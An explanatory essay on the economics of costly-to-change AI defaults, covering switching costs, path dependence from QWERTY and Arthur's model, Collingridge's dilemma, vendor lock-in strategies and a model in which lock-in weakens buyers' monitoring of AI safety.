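# Who Benefits When AI Defaults Are Too Costly to Change

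## What AI defaults are and how they become costly to change

An AI default is what an AI product does, or which model it uses, unless someone changes it. For example, a phone comes with one assistant set to answer voice commands, and a chatbot either keeps or discards notes about its user. When someone asks a model about leaving a steady job, its answer leans towards caution or risk because of how it was trained. Organisations and people build on these defaults, and the more they build, the more money, time and risk a change involves.

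Economists have studied how technologies become costly to change since the 1980s, mostly using older examples such as typewriters, railways and car engines. Their central finding is that a technology with an early lead, sometimes gained by accident, can become so entrenched that nobody finds it worthwhile to switch. Whether anyone profits from this depends partly on the default.

### Three layers of default

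The most visible default is the choice of model or assistant. Google favours its own assistant, Gemini, on phones that run its Android operating system. A user can install a rival in a minute, but the rival may be able to do less. Bologa points out in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (2026) that an assistant rearranging a meeting may need to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply, and that it needs the phone's permission for each. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open eleven such features to competitors. The deadline is July 2027, according to CNN's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). Google objects that deep permissions for outside apps would bypass security safeguards, as Siddiqui reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026), and it has since gone to court. Reuters' *Google Faces UK Push To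 Put AI Assistants on Android* (2026) describes a British plan that targets the preselection itself. Google would have to offer users a choice of search providers, including qualifying AI assistants, when a phone is new and again once a year.

Safety and data settings are another layer of defaults. They determine how strictly a filter blocks requests, how long the vendor (the company supplying the model or product) keeps conversations, and whether the assistant remembers a user from one day to the next. The effects of memory are easy to miss. A user who once asked for short answers, for example, may later get a recommendation without the trade-off behind it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested several models on twenty choices that depend on a person's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance, where a good answer lays out the trade-off. With nothing relevant in memory, the models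 picked an option without doing this in at most 3% of answers. With a stored preference for short answers, a Gemini model did so in 38% of answers and a DeepSeek model in 33%, while another model, Luna, stayed at 3%.

Training also puts value judgements into a model. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), which examines AI advice for autistic users, discusses a general tendency towards caution, in which models may steer people to the safe course when they wanted help with an opportunity. Designers could offer a control for this, for instance by adjusting the model's internal activity along a cautious-to-bold scale, but most commercial chat products offer only a button that produces another answer. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives political examples, such as Chinese models that refuse sensitive questions in line with national content rules,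 and Grok, which Elon Musk and his company xAI promoted as an "anti-woke" chatbot. Jedlička calls such early choices "foundational imprints" and expects some of them to pass into successor models.

### How one firm comes to depend on a model

In the first month, two analysts at an imaginary insurer try a model on thirty old household claims. They write a page of instructions, called the prompt, and read the answers over lunch. If they dislike the results, they can try another vendor's model that afternoon.

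A year later the firm has forty prompts, each of which the analysts have adjusted to suit this model. One stops it from apologising. Another makes it put sums in a table, which a second program then reads. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so switching means rewriting them. The firm would also have to repeat its testing, because the two thousand answers that the claims staff graded before launch all came from this model. The staff have also learned which answers they must check and which they can accept without checking, but nobody has written that down.

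The firm then signs a two-year contract in return for a discount, and its compliance department files an approval that names the model and includes the test results. By this point, one change leads to another, because a new prompt requires a new test and a new test reopens the approval. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists much the same technical ties to a model: workflows, prompt libraries, surrounding tools, and pipelines for fine-tuning (further training on a buyer's own examples). *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adds familiarity and the convenience of using what one's collaborators use.

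Suppose now that a rival model would save the insurer $60,000 a year, and that the firm plans three years ahead, so it expects switching to save $180,000. In the first month, switching costs perhaps $2,000 and is clearly worthwhile. After two years, it costs $250,000, and the firm is locked in, meaning that it is right to stay even though a better option exists. It stays because of the cost of redoing the work, not because of the money already spent on the old prompts, which is gone either way.

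Moving to another vendor has a switching cost. Changing a default while staying with the same vendor has a revision cost, and it matters who pays it. Suppose the insurer's model keeps telling customers to consult a lawyer over a broken window. If a line in the prompt fixes this, the insurer pays for a day's work and a fresh round of tests. If the caution comes from training and no prompt removes it, only the vendor can change it, and the vendor has other customers who may like the caution. When a vendor retires a model, requests to it fail, and the buyer has to pay to rewrite and retest for the successor even though the vendor made the decision.

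The two costs can differ. If every vendor's model is cautious in the same way, the insurer might switch cheaply and gain nothing. But the costs also interact, because a customer who cannot leave has less power to obtain a revision. Burnat and Davidson model this with a buyer that monitors the AI system for harm because evidence of harm lets it recover part of its loss. Lock-in shrinks the recoverable part from δ to δ/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost, so the buyer keeps a tenth of its recourse at *s* = 9 and half at *s* = 1. In their worked example, lowering *s* from 9 to 1 alone makes the buyer monitor more and the vendor prevent more, and the probability of harm falls from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding a strong independent audit reduces that probability to zero, and the buyer stops monitoring. The parameters are round numbers chosen to show the mechanism, so the direction of the effect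 is more informative than its size.

### Path dependence and the QWERTY keyboard

The insurer ended up where it did partly because two analysts happened to try one model first. Economists call such a process path-dependent. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines this as a process in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

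David's example is the keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman quickly type the brand name TYPE WRITER using only that row. QWERTY did not yet look permanent. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that avoided jamming altogether were appearing. A competing layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters in its home row that could spell over 70% of English words.

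Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David traces this to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and was developed on Remington's QWERTY layout. A typewriter was now worth buying only if the buyer could find typists who knew its keyboard, a condition David calls technical interrelatedness. Each office that bought QWERTY gave typists more reason to learn it, and each typist who learned it gave other offices more reason to buy it. The system also had economies of scale, becoming cheaper to use as it spread. Because manufacturers could change a keyboard at little expense but typists could not easily relearn one, manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

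Few employers would pay to retrain a typist who might take the skill elsewhere. The US Navy did retrain typists on the rival Dvorak layout in a 1940s experiment, and David reports that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. However, in *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. David called the QWERTY story illustrative and made no claim about how much of the economy works this way.

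The insurer's prompts and staff habits correspond to the typists' training, and the vendors' software corresponds to the machines. Between 1895 and 1905, the makers of competing machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. A trained typist was then tied to a layout but could use any of these machines, so the manufacturers still had to compete for the sale. A rival AI vendor does the same thing when it accepts the incumbent's request format and prompts. Lock-in to a standard and lock-in to a supplier can look alike from inside a firm, but they affect the price it pays very differently.

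### Arthur's model, with numbers

David wrote about one technology, while the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the general case of increasing returns, in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, for instance because experience improves it. His model appeared first as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then as the article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

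Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each immediately chooses between two competing technologies, A and B. Half of them lean towards A and get 10 + *n*<sub>A</sub> from A and 8 + *n*<sub>B</sub> from B, where *n* is the number of earlier adopters of each technology. The other half lean towards B and get 8 + *n*<sub>A</sub> from A and 10 + *n*<sub>B</sub> from B. Everyone knows the current payoffs and chooses the technology with the higher one.

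| Earlier adopters of A and B | A-leaning newcomer gets | B-leaning newcomer gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 from A, 8 from B | 8 from A, 10 from B | Each takes its favourite |
| 2 and 0 | 12 from A, 8 from B | 10 from A, 10 from B | B-leaning newcomer is indifferent |
| 3 and 0 | 13 from A, 8 from B | 11 from A, 10 from B | Both take A |
| 12 and 9 | 22 from A, 17 from B | 20 from A, 19 from B | Both take A |

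A B-leaning newcomer switches to A when 8 + *n*<sub>A</sub> exceeds 10 + *n*<sub>B</sub>, that is, when A is ahead by more than two, whatever the totals. From then on every newcomer takes A, so the lead widens and B never recovers. By symmetry, B wins if it gets more than two ahead.

Until that happens, each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. At the start, each technology has an even chance of taking the whole market. If the first arrival prefers A, and a coin toss settles any ties, A's chance rises to 5 in 7. A second such arrival raises it to 13 in 14. On average, the contest ends after just over six adopters. An observer who knew everyone's tastes and every payoff, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one technology would win, but not which one.

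The option that wins is not necessarily the better one. If B improves by two with each adopter while A still improves by one, three A-leaning arrivals in a row still lock in A. After a hundred adoptions of A, an A-leaning newcomer gets 110 from A and 8 from B, but would have gotten 208 from B if the same hundred people had chosen it. This happens even though each adopter chose the option that was better for them at the time. A modest subsidy does not help either. With the original numbers and a hundred adopters on A alone, a B-leaning newcomer gets 108 from A and 10 from B, so a subsidy for B has to exceed 98 to change the choice, and it has to grow with every further adoption of A.

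The result depends on the model's assumptions. Arthur notes that the two technologies may go on sharing the market if the benefits of adoption level off, and some benefits of AI adoption, such as staff familiarity, plausibly do. In Hila's version of the model, as more people delegate work to AI, undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them, so quality falls while the advantage of doing as others do keeps rising. The technologies in Arthur's model have no owner who can set a price, so the model explains how a lead becomes permanent but not who, if anyone, makes money from it.

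### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to choose well early, before choices become difficult to change. In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observes that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time those consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, roads, suburbs and industries had grown up around the car.

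The insurer faces this dilemma on a small scale. Thirty test claims are too few to show that a model is a little too cautious with a certain kind of customer, and by the time thirty thousand live claims have shown it, the insurer has accumulated a lot of approval paperwork for the model. Technical entanglement makes a technology harder to control, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to a further obstacle, the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

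Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply, and to keep other options open. For a buyer of AI, that might mean running two vendors' models side by side. Croy (1996) raises a serious objection in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to buy requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the foresight Collingridge says is missing. Croy proposes, more modestly, that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct. That seems about right for the insurer, which cannot protect itself against every flaw in a model but can at least keep its prompts and test cases in a form that another vendor's model could use.

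### Who gains

There are three main views on who gains once a default is costly to change. The first is that vendors gain, because a buyer who cannot afford to leave will accept higher prices or worse terms. The second is that competition returns the gain to buyers, because vendors who expect to profit from captive customers will bid against each other to win them. The third is that stability benefits everyone, because people can plan, test and build safely only on something that does not keep changing.

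## The case that vendors gain from costly change

In the simplest model of switching costs, a vendor can charge an existing customer more than a rival would, by up to the cost of switching. Suppose serving a buyer costs the vendor 50 a year, a rival charges 50, and moving to the rival would cost the buyer 30. In year two, the buyer can stay and pay the vendor's price, or leave and pay 50 plus 30. The vendor can therefore charge up to 80 without losing the sale, for a profit of up to 30.

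The switching cost limits the total overcharge, however many years it covers. Over five years, if the rival guaranteed a price of 50 throughout, the incumbent could add only 6 a year, because the buyer would pay to switch only once. For the imaginary insurer described earlier, switching would cost $250,000 and save $180,000 over three years, so its vendor could raise the bill by a total of nearly $70,000 over those years before the insurer had a reason to leave.

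Economists developed this theory in the 1980s. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) models products that are identical until a customer buys one. After that, switching can mean learning to use another product, paying to set it up, or losing a repeat-purchase discount. With only a few sellers, prices can then be as high as if the sellers had colluded, even though each acts alone.

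The example depends on conditions that *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out in a survey of the theory. The most important is that the vendor cannot commit to future prices. If a contract fixed the price for both years at the start, the buyer would compare two-year totals and the switching cost would give the vendor no power. The buyer must also value the service at more than 80. Vendors may also give up some of the later profit through year-one discounts, which are the basis of the opposing view.

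The ceiling of 80 depends on the rival's costs. If the incumbent cuts its cost of serving the buyer to 40 while the rival still needs 50, the price can stay at 80 and the incumbent keeps the whole saving. If the rival's costs fall to 35, the ceiling drops to 65. If they fall below 20 while the incumbent still needs 50, the incumbent can keep the buyer only by selling at a loss. The cost of running AI models has been falling quickly, but a captive buyer benefits only to the extent that rivals' costs fall too.

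Buyers also differ in their switching costs. Suppose these are spread evenly between 0 and 60, so that the average is still 30, and the incumbent cannot tell which buyer has which cost. At a price of 80, half of the buyers leave. The incumbent makes 30 on each buyer who stays, or 15 per original buyer, which is the most it can make with a single price. Knowing each buyer's switching cost would double its profit. An AI vendor that negotiates large contracts one by one, and can see how much a buyer has stored and how many requests it sends, can probably estimate that buyer's switching cost fairly well.

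### Prices when new buyers keep arriving

A vendor that must charge all buyers the same price faces a harder choice, since a price high enough to exploit existing buyers will put off new ones. Farrell and Shapiro (1988), in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs*, studied two competing firms in a market where one new buyer arrives in each period and one established buyer remains. The firm with the established buyer typically serves only that buyer, at a high price, and leaves the newcomer to its rival. Because the newcomer's only other offer is that high price, the rival can charge more than its own costs, so both firms profit even though the rival started the period with no captive buyers.

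*Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) extended the analysis to an unlimited number of periods, with new buyers arriving and some old ones leaving in each. In their model, prices and profits were higher than without switching costs, and this result did not depend much on the particular assumptions.

Farrell and Klemperer give two reasons for this. A firm that lets its rival win more buyers today will face a less aggressive rival tomorrow, because the rival will have more captive buyers to exploit. New buyers also respond less to a price cut, since they expect to stay for years and suspect the cut will not last. If they believed it would last, firms could instead compete harder on price, because buyers unsure of their future needs would care more about the permanent saving than about which product suits them best today.

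These results are mostly theoretical. Klemperer's (2005) short overview, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, reports that switching costs raise profits in most models. It finds little convincing empirical evidence for this, although the few laboratory experiments also suggest it. In the models, a small newcomer can still grow by signing buyers who have no supplier yet, but a vendor that needs to win over its rivals' existing buyers will struggle.

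### Why AI vendors want switching costs

If switching costs raise profits, firms have a reason to create them. Klemperer's example is the razor maker Gillette, which repeatedly changed its razors so that other manufacturers could not sell blades to fit them. Ideally, a firm makes it hard for its own customers to leave and easy for its rivals' customers to join. According to Farrell and Klemperer, Gillette and its rivals each tried to make blades that fitted the others' razors while preventing the others' blades from fitting their own. An AI vendor would do the same if it accepted requests written for a rival's model but made its own stored memory hard to export.

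*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, August 2026) argues that AI vendors need switching costs more than most companies do, because selling raw model output is a poor business. Vendors usually charge for output by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In economic theory, when several firms sell the same product and have the same production costs, they have reason to undercut each other until the price only just covers the cost of producing one more unit. Real industries usually avoid this result, known as the Bertrand paradox, because their products differ or their customers are scattered.

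Narayanan and Kapur think AI vendors have few such protections. At least three companies sell leading models that perform similarly, and for a growing share of tasks a cheaper model with downloadable weights is good enough. The vendors' costs are similar, and each can serve customers almost anywhere. Routing software lets a buyer send the same request to any of several vendors. This removes the technical work of connecting to a new supplier, though the insurer would still have had to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests.

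They estimate that the industry must recover between $4 trillion and $8 trillion of investment. Recovering that in five years at a net profit margin of 5% would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. Airlines, which also invest heavily and sell interchangeable products, typically earn net margins of 2% to 4%. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Gross margins don't subtract expenses such as research and sales, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they help explain why AI vendors would rather resemble software companies.

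The historical comparison is open to dispute. Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton colleague who agrees with Narayanan and Kapur on many other points, attributes the thin profits of railways and electricity companies mainly to regulation. If he is right, selling raw output might be more profitable than they expect, at least as long as regulators don't intervene. Others think a shortage of computing power will keep prices up, though Narayanan and Kapur regard this as temporary.

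### How vendors can tie buyers in

Narayanan and Kapur expect vendors to escape this trap by selling products and services built on top of the model. Much of the switching cost would then come from embedding the system in a buyer's work. Stored conversations and indexed documents would add to the prompts and tests that already tie the insurer to its model. This material is often hard to move to another vendor, even if the models stay interchangeable. The most deeply embedded product is an AI agent sold as a "digital worker", which is used by every team and picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is an early example. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a company could find such an agent practically impossible to drop unless the vendor builds in portability.

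They acknowledge obstacles to this. Most company records already sit in older systems from firms such as Salesforce and SAP, where AI vendors cannot easily reach them. Open standards could also make the software that connects agents to those systems easy to replace, and more of the profit would then go to the companies that install it or to the buyers.

Outside developers could also tie buyers to a vendor, as they did with Microsoft Windows, which became more useful to its users with each new program. So far, AI vendors have had little success with this. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT did not become popular, and Claude has too few add-ons to keep customers from leaving. Training on customers' data might work better. Most companies refuse to allow it, but a vendor may need only one willing customer in each industry to get started, and the improved model would then attract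 the others.

Contracts are a more familiar way to make leaving expensive. Vendors already use some of the standard terms, such as multi-year agreements, discounts for committed spending and prepaid credits. But experienced purchasing departments can insist on portability before they sign, and competition authorities can easily spot a restrictive contract.

Bundling makes an AI assistant harder for buyers to turn down. Microsoft includes Copilot in office software that companies already pay for, and Google does the same with Gemini, so the assistant seems to cost nothing extra, while a rival has to persuade the buyer to approve a new expense. Only companies with an established product can bundle this way. Costly change may therefore benefit Microsoft and Google more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which often rent computing power from the large companies they compete with.

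Habit can keep people with a vendor even when no technical barrier stops them from switching. Staff become skilled at directing one vendor's tools and get worse at doing the work unaided. Some users also grow attached to a model's manner, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after protests over its withdrawal. When quality is hard to judge even afterwards, as with legal advice or a strategy paper, buyers tend to rely on reputation and stay with a supplier they trust, so a rival's lower price matters less.

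A vendor with captive buyers could also charge a share of the money saved, or a fee for each customer complaint resolved, instead of billing by the token. Its income would then rise with the value of the work. Narayanan and Kapur consider this unlikely in the short term, because vendors cannot yet measure such results well. With a fee per complaint, buyers would pack several problems into one complaint, and vendors would close complaints without solving them.

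Most of this is a forecast. Narayanan and Kapur start by observing that buyers of raw model output can leave easily today, and they express doubts about nearly every method they list. Their argument is stronger on what vendors have reason to try than on how much vendors have gained so far.

### Keeping the buyer without raising the price

A vendor can also profit from lock-in while charging a low price in year two. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a vendor that sells alone in year one and faces a rival in year two. The buyer adapts the vendor's model into an application and pays a fee per unit of use. The vendor chooses a high or low fee for year one and decides how open to be, meaning how much of its documentation, tools and model weights it publishes.

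Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the buyer uses it more. But the buyer can later reuse much of what the incumbent publishes to adapt the rival's model. By contrast, what the buyer learns from using the incumbent's model lowers the cost of adapting only that model. Xu and colleagues write the strength of this learning as *k*, the amount of year-one use as *Q*, and openness as *η*. At equal year-two fees, the buyer stays if *kQ* is at least *η*, meaning that its experience saves it at least as much in adapting the incumbent's model as the published material would save it in adapting the rival's.

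The vendor then has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, with a low fee of 0.5, a high fee of 2.5 and openness of up to 1.5. Profits cover both years.

| Learning strength *k* | Best strategy for the vendor | Year-one fee | Openness | Vendor's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
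| 0.10 | Harvest: earn now, let the buyer go | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 35.5 |
| 0.20 | Defend: publish less to keep the buyer | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| 0.25 | Dominate: charge less to build experience | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 | 40.5 |

When learning is weak, keeping the buyer would cost the vendor too much, so it publishes everything and earns what it can in year one. With learning at 0.20, the vendor withholds most of the material that would help the buyer leave. Its profit is only 0.1 higher than under Harvest, but the buyer's is 16.5 lower, because the buyer spends both years adapting a model that is harder to work with. With learning at 0.25, both benefit from lock-in. The low fee encourages heavy use, which gives the buyer enough experience with the model to stay even though the vendor withholds little.

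In all three cases, the buyer pays the low fee in year two because, within the range the model covers, learning is never strong enough for the incumbent to keep the buyer at the high fee. The vendor gains by keeping the business, and whether the buyer loses depends on how the vendor keeps it. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two vendors' models are equally capable and that the buyer considers only the current year when deciding how much to invest. A buyer that looked ahead might hesitate to build so much experience with one model.

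The vendor can also respond to policies meant to help buyers by changing its price, which can leave buyers worse off. Suppose a regulator requires full openness when *k* is 0.25. The vendor can no longer keep the buyer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee in year one and returns to Harvest. The buyer's profit falls from 40.5 to 35.5. Total welfare, which also counts the two vendors and the application's users, still rises. It falls only when *k* is above roughly 0.257, close to the model's upper limit of 0.267. Xu and colleagues call this loss an openness trap, and it can disappear if some of the buyer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

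A subsidy for buyers can also backfire. In another illustration, the government pays the buyer 0.5 per unit of use. For a narrow range of learning strengths, the vendor responds by raising its year-one fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the buyer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it. The vendor also publishes less, and the buyer's profit falls while the vendor's rises.

### When the buyer pays in safety

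Farrell and Klemperer point out that vendors can also exploit captive buyers by letting quality slip. In *Optimal Contracts with Lock-In* (1989), Farrell and Shapiro considered sellers whose quality cannot be verified by a court or any other outsider. If the seller can see how much the buyer has spent on setting up, the market can still reach the best outcome, even with short contracts. If the seller cannot see this, one possible result is that quality is too low and nobody switches. Safety fits the description of unverifiable quality fairly well, since it would be hard to prove in court how much effort a vendor had put into preventing a rare failure.

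Burnat and Davidson apply similar reasoning to AI in the model introduced earlier, where a high switching cost reduced the share of its losses that a buyer could recover. The vendor moves first, choosing how easily outsiders can inspect the system (its auditability) and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer sees both choices and adopts the system if its auditability meets a minimum set by purchasing rules or certification. The buyer then decides how closely to monitor the system in use. If harm occurs, evidence of it may emerge, and this is more likely when the system is more auditable and the buyer monitors it more closely. If evidence does emerge, a regulator can penalise the vendor and the buyer can recover part of its loss.

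Suppose the insurer's model sometimes rejects valid claims. Checking more answers by hand would produce evidence of this, but it takes staff time, and the evidence is useful only if the insurer can act on it. A firm might obtain compensation if it could credibly threaten to leave. Without that option, it will probably get very little, so it checks less.

The vendor anticipates this. More auditability costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor provides only the required minimum. It increases spending on prevention only while each extra dollar cuts expected penalties by more than a dollar. When buyers monitor less, less evidence emerges, so expected penalties fall and the vendor spends less on prevention. Its documents still meet the standard, however high the switching cost. Burnat and Davidson call this combination of full visible compliance and too little prevention "proxy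 compliance".

In their worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and each unit of prevention lowers that probability by one unit. The table's rows for switching costs of 9 and 1 are theirs. The other two rows follow from the same equations and show the extremes.

| Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring by buyer | Prevention by vendor | Probability of harm |
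|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 9 | None | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | None | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0 | None | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | Strong | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability corresponds to the drop in switching cost from 9 to 1, but the strong audit in the last row would prevent all harm even without portability. In the model, the vendor prevents all harm once its exposure to penalties reaches 0.6. The required minimum of auditability provides 0.18 of that, so an audit that adds 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. Free switching alone still leaves harm at 0.21. Lock-in makes the safety problem worse, but most of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting evidence.

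In this example, lock-in also hurts the buyer more than it helps the vendor. If one instance of harm costs the buyer 1, raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 lowers the vendor's prevention spending plus expected penalties from about 0.124 to 0.102. It raises the buyer's expected loss, including the cost of monitoring, from about 0.242 to 0.365. The buyer therefore loses 0.123, more than five times the 0.022 that the vendor saves. In the pricing example, the vendor gained exactly what the buyer lost.

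### What would make the vendor do more

Burnat and Davidson compare four ways of getting the vendor to prevent more harm. An independent audit works whether or not the buyer monitors the vendor. Mandatory incident reporting has a similar effect, provided that reports reach the regulator in a usable form and lead to action. Liability tied directly to harm works even when nobody can inspect the vendor's system. Portability works only by giving the buyer a better reason to monitor, so it helps most when the buyer bears much of the harm and knows how to look for it. If the harm falls entirely on other people, such as job applicants whom a faulty system rejects, the buyer in this model does not monitor at all, and making it easier to switch has no effect.

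Portability can even lower total welfare, because monitoring uses resources. Burnat and Davidson find that a small reduction in switching costs helps only if the benefit of the extra prevention exceeds the cost of the extra monitoring. In the model, a stronger audit always helps when prevention is below the ideal level, but the model leaves out the cost of running the audit.

They also compare these measures with European law. The EU's AI Act requires extensive documentation, but as long as the vendor controls it, that documentation mainly affects the visible minimum. The Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models itself, which is closer to an independent audit, and requires vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. European liability rules are weaker. The Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025,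 and although the revised Product Liability Directive covers software, a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

An audit can become a formality, since auditors and the companies they inspect may both want the process to look rigorous. In the model, such an audit adds almost nothing to the vendor's exposure. The result therefore depends on auditors having real access and the right to publish their findings, and on a regulator being willing to act on them.

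The model's numbers are illustrative, and it has only one vendor and one period, so the vendor has no competitors and no reputation to protect. That matters for who gains, because a buyer that would lose 0.123 from lock-in while its vendor gained 0.022 would have good reason to pay for an easy exit before signing, and a second vendor would have good reason to offer one.

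## The case that competition returns the gain to buyers

If lock-in costs a buyer more than it earns the vendor, somebody can make money by preventing it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis built their criticism of the lock-in literature on this idea, starting with its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Their article drew on typing experiments and ergonomic studies, three of which found typists only about 2% to 6% faster on the rival Dvorak layout. If retraining takes twenty working days and raises a typist's speed by 5%, the typist needs 400 working days to make up the lost work, compared with the ten days that David reported. An office that keeps QWERTY may therefore be choosing sensibly.

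### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three situations that people tend to confuse. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when the insurer picks at random between two equally good models. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, the only kind that is an error somebody could have corrected, people end up with the worse option even though they know of a better one that would repay the cost of choosing it.

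The insurer is a second-degree case if its model was the best on sale when it signed. Switching would now cost $250,000 and save $180,000. Liebowitz and Margolis treat switching costs like any other cost, so they don't consider it inefficient to forgo an improvement that costs more than it is worth.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect remediable errors to be rare because each one is an opportunity for profit. The technologies in Arthur's model had no owner, and adding one changes the outcome. In the version where B improves by two with each adopter and A by one, a newcomer who leans towards A gets 13 from A and 8 from B once three people have chosen A. An owner of B could pay the newcomer about 5 to choose B, the next person about 3 and the one after that about 1. B is then the better choice for everyone, and the owner can recover the whole outlay by charging the next three adopters about 1, 3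 and 5. If A also has an owner, the two will bid against each other, but the owner of the better technology can afford to bid more. Using one of Arthur's tables and assuming a hundred adopters, they calculate that the owner of the better option could profitably spend up to 2,090 and the owner of the worse one up to 1,450.

Supporters of this view cite the video recorder as a historical case. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its small cassette held one hour of recording at first. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, and in the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, so an early lead did not keep buyers from choosing the product they preferred. But most eventual buyers did not own a recorder yet, so VHS sales could grow without any Betamax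 owners switching.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replies that this classification makes serious lock-in rare by definition. If everyone would gain from a move even after all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have moved. David uses "lock-in" for any state, good or bad, that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. He adds that governments can sometimes fix problems that private bargaining cannot, and that the owners and employees of competing firms care who wins even when efficiency is unaffected.

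His most useful objection is that the cost of switching may result from earlier choices that people could have avoided. Before 2000, for example, firms paid to repair old software that could not handle the new date, although a different date format might once have been trivial to adopt. Suppose the insurer could have spent $20,000 at the start to keep its prompts and tests portable, halving its switching cost to $125,000. Had it done so, it would now switch and end up $35,000 ahead. A sceptic would answer that if this was foreseeable, some vendor should have offered portability as a selling point. The disagreement is then about how well buyers and vendors anticipate switching costs when they sign.

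### Competing for the first sale

In the earlier pricing example, serving a buyer costs 50 a year, switching costs 30, and the vendor can charge 80 in year two. Vendors who foresee that margin of 30 will compete for it by cutting the year-one price to 20, where the loss in year one cancels the gain in year two. The buyer pays 20 and then 80, for a total of 100, the same as if switching were free. Economists call this pattern "bargain then rip-off".

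The table shows what happens when the conditions change. The buyer values the service at 120 a year, and the figures ignore interest.

| Situation | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free switching, several vendors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Switching cost of 30, vendors look ahead and compete | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Vendors ignore year two | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Only one vendor in year one, buyer ignores year two | 120 | 80 | 200 |
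| Switching cost unexpectedly rises from 30 to 60 | 20 | 110 | 130 |

The discount depends more on the vendors' foresight than on the buyer's. As long as vendors bid for the year-two margin, even a buyer who never thinks about year two gets the discount. The buyer's foresight matters when some vendors are easier to leave than others. A vendor that guarantees a free exit cannot recover a first-year loss later, so it has to charge 50 in both years. Both vendors charge the same total over the two years, but a buyer who looks only at the first bill will choose the one charging 20 in year one.

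Looking ahead also helps a buyer who has only one vendor in year one. If a rival will arrive next year and charge 50, the buyer can wait and get that price without paying to switch. The buyer will therefore pay at most 90 in year one, and 170 over both years. With free switching, the lone vendor would have charged 120 and then 50, also 170 in total. Foresight thus protects the buyer from the cost of lock-in, but the lack of competition in year one still costs it 70.

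A switching cost that grows after signing does the buyer no harm if every vendor expects the growth, because competing vendors will cut their year-one prices to match. In the last row of the table, vendors expected a switching cost of 30, but it reached 60 because the buyer built far more on the model than anyone had planned, and the winning vendor keeps the extra 30. If vendors had foreseen the full 60, the year-one price would have fallen to minus 10, so the winner would have paid the buyer to sign. Vendors will hesitate to do this because some customers would take the money and never use the product.

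Even perfect competition can return to buyers only what the vendor gains. In Burnat and Davidson's safety example, the buyer would still bear 0.101 of its 0.123 loss if competition made vendors pass on everything they saved.

### Do switching costs raise prices?

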